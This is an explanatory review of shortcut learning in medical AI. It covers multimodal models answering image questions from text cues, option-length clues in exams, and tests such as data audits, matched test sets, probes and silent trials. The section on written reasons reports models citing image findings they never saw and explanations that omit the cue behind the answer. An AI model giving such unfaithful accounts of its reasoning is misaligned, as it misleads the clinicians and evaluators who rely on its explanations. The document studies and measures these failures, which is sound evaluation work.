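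Without the image, three of the models answered correctly 5 to 9 percentage points more often when the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", although a cautious model should have chosen "Unknown". Ignoring that option would be enough to produce the gain. If GPT-5 had spread its wrong answers evenly over four options and then ruled out one of them, its accuracy would have risen from 37.7% to about 45%. So the models were still guessing, but the prompt had told them to reply only with one of the options. GPT-4o usually declined to answer anyway, which is why it scored so far below chance.

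The swapped images lowered accuracy by 24 to 34 percentage points in every model except GPT-4o. The researchers take this as a sign that models have learned to associate particular images with particular answers. But a model that always kept the original answer would score 0% on the swapped images, and GPT-5 scored 51.7%, so it often chose the answer that matched the new image. The researchers acknowledge that the new images, which came from an online search, may have been harder to read. For one question, they replaced an image of a brain malformation with one of a cerebral aneurysm. All five models answered "Paget disease", which was neither the old answer nor the new one, so they seem to have misread the new image rather than recalled the old answer.

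### How options can give away an answer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, examined 7,706 medical questions with images, from six collections that include the *JAMA* and *NEJM* questions. One of them has these five options, in a different order:

- colitis
- acute appendicitis "(for right-sided disease)"
- epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of fatty tissue attached to the bowel
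- tubo-ovarian torsion, a twisting of the ovary and its tube
- isolated torsion of the left fallopian tube

Someone who sees only this list can narrow down the answer. Two of the options are torsions, and question writers often put a near copy of the right answer among the wrong ones, so the answer is probably one of these two. Guessing between them gives a test-taker a 50% chance of being right instead of 20%. The note after "appendicitis" suggests that the patient's pain is not on the right, and the last option names the left side. That option is also the more specific of the two torsions, and writers tend to add detail to the right answer so that nobody can dispute it. The last option is the correct answer.

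A model doesn't necessarily reach its answer the same way. One model was given the options and the image, but not the question. It mentioned a label in the image that names the left ovary and fallopian tube, then chose tubo-ovarian torsion, the wrong one of the pair.

Wang and colleagues measured how much such clues help across all the questions by giving models only part of each question. The open models in the table are those whose weights anyone can download. Their column shows the average of 13 configurations, some of which differ only in whether the model's reasoning mode is on. Random guessing would score 22.1%.

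| Input | Open models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 29.7% | 32.1% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 52.3% |
| Question text and options | 54.0% | 61.6% |
| Everything | 62.6% | 73.3% |

The models gain a little from the answer options alone and much more from the question text. The researchers also trained a small model to guess from the options. It answered 38.1% of questions correctly overall, and 57.8% on one collection where chance is 20%, though it was told which collection each question came from.

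Ordinary exams have similar weaknesses. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) studied Spain's January 2026 exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. A test-taker who always chose the longest option would have answered 34.6% of the 839 questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing among four options.

### From a suspected cue to a confirmed shortcut

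A long option is not proof that any model prefers long options. Wang and colleagues therefore grade the evidence about a cue in four steps:

1. **Candidate.** A rule, a person or another model flags a possible cue. In one collection, for example, the right answer is the single longest option in 38.5% of questions.
2. **Support from partial input.** Models still answer the question when they see only part of it, such as the options.
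3. **Support from repair.** Researchers edit the question to remove the cue while keeping its medical meaning and right answer, and the models' answers change.
4. **Expert validation.** Medical experts confirm that the edited question is still sound and that the edit weakened the cue.

A cue that a doctor would need is not a shortcut at any step.

To test the length cue, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite one or two wrong options so that the right one was no longer the longest. They ran 17 model configurations 20 times on the original and edited versions of 306 questions, and accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average. In two other tests, each with 101 questions, accuracy fell by 4.8 points when they removed wording about place or direction that made the right option stand out, and by 3.5 points when they removed words such as "always" and "only" that made wrong options look implausible.

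Any edit might make a question harder, so the researchers checked which options the models switched to. Models chose the lengthened wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unchanged ones 2.9 points less often. When the researchers instead shortened the right option and showed the models only the options, the models chose the right one 6.8 points less often. The difference was only 0.3 points in 21 control questions whose text had not changed. This is good evidence that length itself matters, although the added words may also have made some wrong options more convincing. Experts reviewed 150 of the option edits, covering all three kinds of cue, and found 142 valid, with minor concerns about the other eight.

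#### A benchmark with fewer shortcuts

Wang and colleagues then built MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts. On this set, models average 5.2% accuracy when given the text and options, 12.3% when given only the options, and 26.6% when given the full input.

The figure of 5.2% is suspiciously low, because a model with no clues should still score at chance, which is at least 20% in the collections that supplied these questions. The score is probably so low because the researchers kept only 22.6% of the candidate questions, partly for their difficulty and dependence on the image, which favours questions that models get wrong without the image. Refusals to answer may also have lowered the score. The result therefore doesn't show how much the repairs achieved by themselves.

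A question can still be flawed after its shortcuts are removed. When three medical experts classified 70 of the models' errors on this benchmark, they attributed 29 (41%) mainly to problems with the question or its data, and only two mainly to a shortcut or to fixing on a first impression.

### Why written reasons can mislead

An explanation is faithful if it names what determined the answer. A language model generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees faithfulness. If the model answers first, it then writes reasons that fit that answer. The medical texts it learned from justify diagnoses with symptoms and scan findings, so it will probably mention those even if the length of a multiple-choice option determined its answer.

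Reasoning written before the answer has more influence on it, because the model computes the answer from the question and everything it has written so far. But the written steps can omit the cue that led the model to write them. A cue in the question can also affect the answer directly, because the model still has the whole question as input.

The clearest evidence comes from models explaining answers about images they never received. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.4-mini received only text, little more than "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. It correctly chose sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and cited swollen lymph nodes on both sides of the chest and nodules in the lungs. It had no image, so these findings can't have led it to the answer. GPT-5 also cited visual findings when Gu and colleagues asked it to explain an answer it had given without the image.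 They also found correct answers justified with invented findings, and cases in which further reasoning reinforced an early misreading of the image. These examples come from a manual review, which doesn't show how common such explanations are.

Telling models to think step by step didn't help much either. On about 100 questions, it lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. Models such as GPT-5 and o3 already reason before they answer, so the instruction may have added little.

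Explanations do sometimes expose a shortcut. When Wang and colleagues added to the sarcoidosis question that the patient was uninsured and had little money, GPT-5.4-mini switched to tuberculosis and gave the patient's finances as a reason. When they added to another question that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter, the model changed its answer from the correct parasitic infection to a different one and wrote that the patient's language pointed to it. A doctor could object to either explanation without having suspected the cue beforehand, which is rarely possible with an image classifier's saliency maps.

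But a model's explanation may also mention a cue that the model doesn't need. In another experiment, the researchers erased arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images. With the marks in place, explanations from two families of models, Qwen3.5 and MedGemma, had mentioned them about equally often (41%). In those cases, erasing the marks turned a right answer into a wrong one 13.8% of the time for Qwen3.5 and 4.9% for MedGemma. This difference wasn't apparent from the explanations. These percentages also exclude cases in which a model used a mark that its explanation didn't mention, so a reader couldn't have detected the shortcut from the explanation.

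### Are these results out of date?

The models Gu and colleagues tested came out in 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released better ones. A stronger model encodes more medical knowledge, so it should rely less on clues in the wording.

Results for GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, partly support this. Removing the length cue lowered its accuracy by only 1.8 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 4.3 to a rise of 0.8), compared with 6.3 points for the smallest version, GPT-5.4-nano. The other two repairs lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 0.5 and 1.4 points, also consistent with no effect. Yet GPT-5.4 did better than the open models when shown only the answer options. It seems better at using clues in the options but less dependent on them when it has the whole question.

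Results from the Spanish exams support the same conclusion. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, all released before the exams took place, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the questions. The best configuration answered 795 of the 839 questions correctly. Always choosing the longest option gives only 290 right answers, so that shortcut cannot explain at least 505 of the 795. The study found no clear link between wording cues and whether the models were right. The models did worse on questions with images, even when they could see the images.

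Newer models are not better in every way. When the image was missing, GPT-4o usually declined to answer, while the later OpenAI models guessed. GPT-5.4 also seems to rely on some social details. Wang and colleagues took 302 questions that mentioned details such as the patient's ethnicity, housing or job, and made those details neutral where they weren't needed for the answer. When GPT-5.4's explanation had used such a detail, its answer went from right to wrong in 15.2% of cases, compared with 2.8% for the older MedGemma-27B. Some of these changes may be random, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers used to judge errors but didn't test.

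### Is the flaw in the question or in the model?

If a model can answer an image question from the text alone, the question is the first thing to blame, and exam writers can fix it without changing the model. If a doctor could also answer from the patient's history, the question may not need fixing, as long as nobody presents the score as evidence that the model can read images. A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. GPT-5.4 scored 11.7 points higher with the image and text than with the text alone, and it may have used the image in many questions that it could have answered without it.

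The repairs provide evidence that both the question and the models were flawed. The original question contained a clue, and models used it even though they also had the image and the full text. This matters more for exam scores than for patients, because clinical cases don't come with a list of diagnoses whose lengths hint at the answer. Relying on the clue can therefore make a model look more capable than it is without causing errors in a clinic.

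The sentences about insurance and the interpreter are more worrying. Nothing was wrong with the original questions, and the model had answered them correctly. Medical records often contain this kind of information, so the same error could affect real patients. But these cases don't show how often the error happens, because the researchers chose ones where the effect was clear.

Even a benchmark without shortcuts would measure only performance on its own task. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by almost 17 points on the *JAMA* questions, but it did slightly worse when Gu and colleagues had both models write reports on chest X-rays. GPT-5 scored 0.140 and GPT-4o 0.153 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well their findings matched those in the original reports. MedVERSA, a model built for medical images, scored 0.273.

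## Which tests before deployment can expose a shortcut?

Some tests are designed to find shortcuts, and developers can run them before a model is used on any patient. An average score on patients from the same hospital or another one isn't designed for this. A few of the tests need only the data, while the rest need a trained model or the means to train new ones. The tests can give strong evidence about a cue that someone has named or recorded. Only a few can show that an unnamed cue exists, and they don't identify it.

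### Auditing the data before training

A cue can become a shortcut only if it predicts the label and the model can detect it in the input. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA based an audit called G-AUDIT on these two conditions (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*). The audit doesn't need a finished model. For each case, it needs the input X, such as an image, the label Y, and recorded attributes A, such as the patient's age or the year of the image.

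*Utility* measures how much an attribute reveals about the label:

utility = I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains when we know the attribute. In the invented hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the triangle appears on the images of 80% of the ill patients and 5% of the healthy ones. If we don't know whether a patient's image has the triangle, the uncertainty about the label is 0.72 bits. Of the patients with a triangle, 80% are ill, compared with 5% of the others, so knowing whether it is present reduces the uncertainty to 0.37 bits on average. The triangle's utility is the difference, 0.35 bits. Drenkow and colleagues rescale utility so that 1 means the attribute determines the label, and on that scale the triangle scores 0.48. At the second hospital, where the triangle is equally common in ill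 and healthy patients, it scores 0.

*Detectability* measures how well a network can read the attribute from the input. The researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image and compare its predictions, Â, with the truth:

detectability = I(A; Â).

A network can sometimes predict an attribute without detecting it. If most images from one year show malignant lesions, a network that recognises malignancy can guess the year. The researchers therefore train separate networks for malignant and benign cases when the disease affects the image. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, demonstrated the problem with an "invisible artifact". The researchers assigned a made-up attribute to images, more often to those with malignant lesions, without changing any pixels. Networks still predicted the attribute well above chance.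 When the researchers held the diagnosis constant, the images no longer helped networks predict it.

Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, leaving out those with missing attributes. The label was malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
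| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height of a photograph has nothing to do with cancer, so it probably reflects which camera or clinic produced the image. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions, but the networks could still predict the original height. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but was unrelated to malignancy in these data, which shows why the audit needs both measures.

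If malignant and benign lesions were equally common, a cue with two values and a utility of 0.052 would match the label about 63% of the time. Bender and colleagues found that models began to base their predictions on the patient's scanner when its utility was almost exactly this high.

To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark that any network could detect to the images and varied how strongly it was linked to malignancy. They trained models on these images and tested them on images where every benign lesion had the mark and no malignant one did. When the mark was about as strongly linked to malignancy as year and image height are, AUROC fell by about 0.2. Nobody has measured the loss for real attributes like these. They are harder to detect than the mark, and a new clinic would rarely reverse the link completely, so 0.2 is a rough upper limit.

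The audit also works on text and tables. In 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for stigmatising language, medical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In records of 34,386 intensive care patients, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Like the unmeasured blood urea in Caruana and colleagues' data, these gaps can reflect the staff's judgement.

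A high rank doesn't prove that an attribute is a shortcut. Age ranked fourth for skin lesions, for example, but it is a real risk factor. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which attributes on the list are shortcuts.

#### Cues without a column

G-AUDIT can't rank an attribute that nobody recorded. Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs, for example, had no column in the collection, so a radiologist had to label them by hand. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that G-AUDIT would have found the drains automatically, which seems too optimistic.

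Rulers in skin photographs pose the same problem. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, a co-author, describes data from a cancer clinic, where staff often photograph lesions next to a ruler, and from a general skin clinic with a different camera. A model could learn to associate rulers and good cameras with cancer, then fail on smartphone pictures. The ISIC audit didn't include rulers, but Pavlak and colleagues were able to rank rulers and ink marks in another skin collection because extra public metadata recorded which images contained them.

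The audit can reveal an unrecorded cue indirectly if the cue is correlated with a recorded attribute. For example, if only the cancer clinic uses rulers and its camera produces taller images, image height will rank high. So when a medically meaningless attribute ranks high, it is worth looking through the images. But the audit examines attributes one at a time, so it can miss two that predict the label only in combination.

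### Asking for something the image can't show

A negative control is a test that a model should fail. Researchers train a model to predict something it shouldn't be able to infer from the input. If the model succeeds, it must be using an unintended cue, and the test can show this even when researchers don't know what the cue is.

The best-known example in medical imaging comes from a team led by Dartmouth Health, a hospital system in New Hampshire. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the team used more than 25,000 knee X-rays from a US research programme on arthritis. The researchers trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. (These are not the shares of patients whom the models classified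 correctly.)

A network may predict beer drinking from a knee X-ray by recognising the machine that took it. This can work if people drink less beer around one clinic and that clinic's machine leaves a recognisable pattern. But when researchers removed the influence of site and manufacturer, the models picked up other patterns. They also found that networks could predict the year an X-ray was taken. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Brandon Hill, a co-author of the study, warns that a model kept from learning one such cue will learn another that it had previously ignored.

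Beer drinking may be an imperfect control because men's and women's knees differ. If men in the study drank more beer, a network could predict beer drinking better than chance by recognising sex. That would still be a shortcut, but it wouldn't indicate a fault in how the hospitals collected the images.

A useful control label shares the real label's confounders but not its biology. A coin toss is a poor control because it has no link to the hospital or the machine, so a network would fail to predict it even in badly confounded data. Similarly, a model that can't predict beer drinking might still use a shortcut to predict arthritis, if arthritis is linked to the clinic and beer drinking isn't.

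A successful control shows only that the data contain usable cues. The researchers note that a network trained for another task won't necessarily use those cues, and that their result "merely establishes potential".

### Baselines that can't see the disease

Another test keeps the real label but removes the medical content from the input. Ong Ly and colleagues did this by shuffling the pixels. A simpler version predicts the disease from the image's metadata, without the image itself.

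Badgeley and colleagues compared models for predicting hip fractures at Mount Sinai in New York. A model given only the X-ray had an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC was 0.89 for a model given only facts about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Adding the X-ray to those facts didn't improve the predictions.

This result alone doesn't show that the image model used the same information, but the information was available to it, since networks could identify the scanner model from the X-ray with an AUROC of 1.00 and the order's priority with an AUROC of 0.79.

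A border baseline can test for shortcuts without metadata. The tester covers the lungs or the hip in every image and trains a model on what remains. If the model can still recognise pneumonia from a strip around the edge, the strip must contain a cue, even if nobody has noticed it. Pavlak and colleagues cite a similar test by Bissoto and colleagues, who removed features of the lesion from skin images and measured how well a model could still classify them.

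Whoever runs the test has to decide which part of the image is medically relevant, which can be difficult. The edge of a chest X-ray, for example, shows the shoulders and arms, which reveal something about age. If a model given only the image border scores 0.5, no better than chance, that would rule out useful markers at the edge. A model given the whole image could still use a difference in contrast between the lungs of ill and healthy patients.

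One test compares the full model with a baseline that gets the same images with the area that would show disease covered. If both score 0.85, the full model's score is no evidence that it uses signs of disease. If the baseline scores 0.60 and the full model 0.90, the full model must be using additional information, though that could be a second shortcut inside the covered area.

### Matching the patients in the test set

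Evaluators can test a trained model on patients for whom the suspected cue does not help predict the disease. One way is to use a matched test set, in which the healthy patients resemble the ill ones in everything on record except the disease.

In the triangle example, the first hospital's 1,000 test patients include 160 ill patients with the triangle and 40 without. To match them, the checker needs a group of healthy patients of whom 80% also have the triangle. Only 40 healthy patients have one, so the largest possible group is those 40 plus 10 without it. On this matched set, the cue model still flags 80% of the ill patients but also flags 80% of the healthy ones, and its AUROC drops from 0.875 to 0.5. The lung model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The results are less precise because matching excludes 750 of the 800 healthy patients.

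Badgeley and colleagues tested their hip model in this way. They kept all 207 fracture X-rays in the test set and chose about as many X-rays without fractures, using increasingly strict matching.

| X-rays without fracture | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All in the test set | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
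| Also matched on the hospital's handling of the case | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). The model had apparently learned which patients were likely to have a fracture but almost nothing about what a fracture looks like.

Matching can also make the task harder for a model that doesn't use the shortcut. Patients without a fracture who have just fallen and come in as urgent cases may have other injuries that resemble one. This probably can't explain a drop in performance to chance, but it could explain part of a smaller drop.

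The Mount Sinai model was also unusually likely to rely on such cues. The researchers wanted to compare many models quickly, so they reduced each X-ray to ten numbers that captured the main differences between images. Most of those differences came from the scanner. The training data contained only 572 images with fractures, and software had extracted the labels from doctors' notes.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a stronger hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, which passed with an AUROC of 0.99 on both random and fully matched patients. That model was trained on more fractures and sharper images, and a separate network first cropped each image to the hip joint, which removed anything at the edge. However, the Australian hospital data used for this test contained fewer variables to match on, so the test was less demanding.

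A hospital needs only the model's scores and its own records to do matching, so it can test a commercial model whose workings are secret. The evaluation of Epic's sepsis model used the same kind of data, with a time cut-off to remove cues that appear only after doctors act.

### Changing the cue and leaving the disease alone

Matching depends on finding suitable patients. A checker who can edit the input can instead test the model on a patient's original input and an altered copy, so that only the alteration differs. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping side markers between X-rays, and Adebayo and colleagues did it by adding a tag to calculate the spurious score.

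Pavlak and colleagues used such edits to build a worst-case test for models trained on skin images. They chose JPEG compression, which slightly degrades an image, as the cue and applied it more often to images of malignant lesions in training. In the test, they compressed all the benign images and none of the malignant ones. As they strengthened the link between compression and malignancy in the training data, AUROC on this test soon fell below 0.5, meaning the models ranked lesions worse than chance.

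The researchers also tried 36 combinations of cues and strengths of the link between cue and label. Their audit classified the cue as detectable in 32. The other four all used very light compression, and in those cases the worst-case test had almost no effect on the models. Among cues with equally strong links to the label, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage. This is some of the best evidence that utility and detectability measure something that affects trained models.

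The checker has to know the cue and change it without altering the signs of disease. That is easy for a printed marker, harder for a chest drain that crosses the lung, and so far impossible for whatever reveals a patient's race in an X-ray. As in the marker swap, the checker also has to compare the edit's effect with that of another change, such as an equally large one elsewhere in the image.

If removing a cue from test images doesn't change the score, the model didn't need that cue in those images. It may still use the cue in other images, or use another cue that carries the same information.

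### Probing the model's internal numbers

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from the numbers inside a larger one, called embeddings. If a simple probe can predict patients' sex from a pneumonia model's embeddings, the pneumonia model encodes sex. This test requires the embeddings and a record of each patient's sex, but no edited images.

Cajas and colleagues tested *ShortKit-ML*'s detection methods on artificial embeddings that contained no shortcut. Three of the methods, none of them a probe, falsely detected one every time. Requiring at least seven of twelve methods to agree eliminated the false alarms. With real chest X-rays, simple probes detected sex easily but not race, while some other methods flagged both. The researchers conclude that a model may encode race in a way too complicated for a simple probe to detect.

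That is plausible, since other networks can predict race from X-rays very well. But the evidence from these methods is thin. On one of the two X-ray collections, only two of ten methods flagged race once the researchers excluded the three unreliable ones. Another method that often flagged the X-rays also raised false alarms on all the artificial embeddings of the largest size tested. Age and race also produced identical patterns of results, though they are very different attributes.

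#### Where in the network a cue appears

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied MedCLIP, a public model that learned from chest X-rays and medical text. They attached 17 probes at successive depths of its image network and trained each one to predict disease. They then measured each probe's confidence, meaning how far its predictions were from 50%.

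Earlier work with artificial cues found that noise spread over a whole image affects early layers, while a small object affects late ones. For collapsed lungs, the MedCLIP probes became much more confident after the thirteenth of 16 blocks, and the researchers take this as a sign that the model relies on chest drains. But a collapsed lung, like a drain, appears in only part of the image, so a model that recognised the disease itself might show the same pattern. Among patients with a collapsed lung, confidence was high whether or not they had a drain.

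The study's other figures suggest that drains mattered little. The final probe's AUROC was 0.839 overall, 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without. Whether a patient has a drain can't help separate ill patients from healthy ones within either group, so a model that relied heavily on drains should have done much worse within the groups than overall.

Even this conclusion is uncertain, because the drain labels were poor. Software had labelled the drains for patients without a collapsed lung. When Pedersen and colleagues checked five of these images, they found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". They also found an X-ray of a skull among the chest images. One of the two scanner manufacturers accounted for only four collapsed lungs in the test data. The researchers warn that their results need careful interpretation.

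#### Why an encoded cue may do nothing

Suppose that a model condenses each X-ray into two numbers, h₁ for the shadow in the lung and h₂ for the patient's sex, and computes its pneumonia score as

score = 3h₁ + 0h₂.

A probe can predict the patient's sex perfectly from h₂, even though changing h₂ would not change the model's score. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and the network may have learned some of them only because they describe images well in general.

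In the skin-lesion data, Drenkow and colleagues could recover sex fairly well from a model trained to predict malignancy, with a score of 0.77 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The model probably did not rely on sex, because sex was almost useless for predicting malignancy in those data. After a positive probe result, the checker therefore still needs to test whether the model uses the attribute. A negative result is also limited, because a more flexible probe might succeed where a simple one fails.

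### Varying how much the model encodes

Brown and colleagues developed a method called shortcut testing to find out whether an attribute encoded by a model does any harm. They vary how strongly the model encodes the attribute and check whether its errors change too.

Researchers gave a model that detects fluid around the lungs a second output, which predicts age and shares its inner layers with the first. During training, they could strengthen the age output's influence so that the shared layers carried more information about age, or reverse it so that the layers carried less. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, then measured how accurately a probe could predict age from each model and how unequally each model performed across ages.

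Brown and colleagues based their measure of inequality, s, on how quickly sensitivity and the false-alarm rate change with age. Performance differs by about e^(10s) − 1 per decade of age. For the models trained on skewed data, s averaged 0.038, which gives the 47% difference per decade that they reported.

If models use age as a shortcut, those that encode less age information should be fairer. A negative correlation in the table indicates this pattern, because the researchers measured encoding by the probe's error in years, and a larger error means less age information.

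| Task and training data | Age gap between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, skewed data | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, balanced data | close to none | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The effusion results are what a working test should produce. The correlation was strongest when the researchers deliberately skewed the data and wasn't significant when they removed the age gap. In another experiment, they found that models that detect enlarged hearts used race as a shortcut, and that some of the fairer models performed as well as the original.

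For acne, the test found no significant shortcut, even though the model encoded age strongly, the age gap was large, and performance differed by up to 53% per decade. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes of such differences, for example that a condition looks different in some patients or that its labels are worse for them. If one of these is the cause, removing the age information wouldn't make the model fair.

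The test hasn't ruled out a small shortcut for acne. The acne correlation, −0.18, falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, but it is nearly as large as the −0.22 in the original effusion data, which just passes the threshold and counted as a shortcut.

Shortcut testing also requires the training data, every patient's age and enough computing power to train many models, so an outside hospital could rarely run it. The result describes the training procedure and doesn't measure how strongly any one finished model relies on age.

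### Removing a shortcut once someone has found it

Developers who find a shortcut can try to train a model that doesn't rely on it. Müller and Berens compared several ways to do this, using handwritten digits and two kinds of medical image. In one medical task, models were trained to detect effusion in chest X-rays, and the shortcut was the patient's sex. The researchers selected the training data so that 95% of the images showed either women without effusion or men with it. In the other, models were trained to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial filter that removed some fine detail.

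Rebalancing repeats the rare combinations, such as women with effusion, until they are as common as the others. Adversarial training penalises the model if a second network can predict the confounder from its embeddings. The remaining methods split the embedding into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the confounder, and minimise

classification error + λ × dependence between z₁ and z₂.

A higher λ puts more weight on keeping the two parts separate. The methods differ in how they measure dependence. The table gives AUROCs, including those for test sets in which the researchers reversed the link between the cue and the disease.

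| Method | Effusion, standard test | Effusion, link reversed | Drusen, link reversed | Training time in minutes (effusion, drusen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6, 5 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2, 6 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19, 11 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14, 11 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3, 10 |
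| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52, 76 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 5, 9 |

Simple rebalancing produced most of the improvement for effusion. Adding distance correlation helped little there but helped more with drusen. The mutual information method did about as well as this combination but took much longer. On the digits, it took 501 minutes, compared with one minute for the uncorrected model. Maximum mean discrepancy made the effusion model worse on the standard test.

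After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the disease part of the embedding 67% of the time, compared with 85% without correction and 54% with distance correlation added. But adding distance correlation barely changed the AUROCs, so the remaining information about sex seems to have done little harm.

These gains appeared when the link between cue and disease was extreme. The methods helped less when the link was weaker, and on the digits they made no substantial difference until it reached about 85%. Müller and Berens defend using the extreme setting because the link in the COVID-19 datasets was about as strong.

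A shortcut can improve performance for patients to whom it still applies, but the benchmark has no effusion results from test patients with the same 95% link as in training. The table therefore can't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose without the shortcut if its patients resembled the training data.

All the corrections need a record of the confounder for every training image, and each experiment dealt with only one confounder. Müller and Berens warn, as the knee researchers do, that a model may switch to another shortcut. The developer therefore has to rerun the tests after a correction, including those for cues that the old model didn't use.

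### What a checker needs for each test

| Test | What the checker must know beforehand | Access needed | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Which attributes to record | Data with those attributes | No recorded attribute is both predictive and easy to detect |
| Negative control | An outcome that shares the label's confounders but not its biology | Images and that outcome | The model found no usable cue for that outcome |
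| Metadata baseline | Which records reflect care and not disease | Those records and the labels | Those records don't predict the label |
| Border baseline | Which region shows the disease | Images and labels | The rest of the image doesn't predict the label |
| Matched test set | The likely confounders | The model's scores and patient records | The score doesn't depend on those confounders |
| Altered cue | The cue and how to change it alone | Permission to submit altered inputs | That change doesn't matter in those cases |
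| Probe | The attribute | Embeddings and the recorded attribute | That type of probe can't read the attribute |
| Shortcut testing | The attribute and a measure of fairness | Training data and the means to retrain | Encoding more or less of the attribute has no detectable effect on fairness |

Negative controls and border baselines are the most useful tests when nobody suspects a particular shortcut, and they take little more work than training one extra model. Altering a cue gives the clearest evidence about a finished model. A developer could reasonably start with the controls and baselines and use the results to decide which cues to alter.

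Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024, 37 of them in detail, for *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*. They conclude that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

Missing data may be part of the reason. When Badgeley and colleagues published their hip study in 2019, the largest public collections of X-rays and scans didn't include the scanner's settings or how the hospital handled the case. A team using only these collections could at best match patients on age and sex. In the hip study, that would have given an AUROC of 0.76, and the model would have passed.

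## Can shortcut errors be found after deployment?

Once a hospital starts using a model, it can track the model's performance on its own patients and machines, month after month. The hospital is then likely to notice a shortcut that stops working for most patients at once, but it can easily miss one that fails a small group. Some errors are never found, because the decision based on the model's output prevents anyone from learning the right answer.

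A cautious hospital introduces a model in stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal about a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | The hospital runs the model on its past patients | A cue that is missing here, or predicts something else |
| Silent trial | The model scores live patients, but staff don't see the scores | A cue that existed only in archived data |
| Limited release | A few staff use the output, and a second expert checks it | Errors that ordinary care wouldn't bring to light |
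| Monitoring | The hospital tracks inputs, outputs and outcomes | A cue that stops working later |
| Investigation of errors | Experts look for what the wrong cases have in common | A group of patients that nobody had recorded |

### Silent trials

Archived images can contain traces of what doctors already knew, such as a radiologist's arrows. A silent trial removes some of these traces because the model has to score each patient when staff would need the score. The model also doesn't influence treatment, so patients have the same outcomes they would have had without it.

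In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report that their model at first performed badly in a silent trial. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data but 0.50 in the silent trial, which ran from August to December 2020 and included images of 523 kidneys. At the chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney in the trial.

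The researchers suspected three changes: the new patients were younger, more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different. Giving the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.84. The same kind of model, retrained on both sets of data, scored 0.92 in a second silent trial.

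Kwong and colleagues call the problem dataset drift. It probably wasn't a shortcut, because if all the training images were JPEGs, the format couldn't have helped the model tell obstructed kidneys from others. The trial revealed a failure that nobody had predicted, which few pre-deployment tests can do. But the researchers looked for a cause only because the score had fallen sharply, so a model whose shortcut still worked in the clinic would have passed the trial.

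The label is also a weakness because the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated on it. A cue that reflects the surgeons' habits would therefore look like a sign of disease in the silent trial too.

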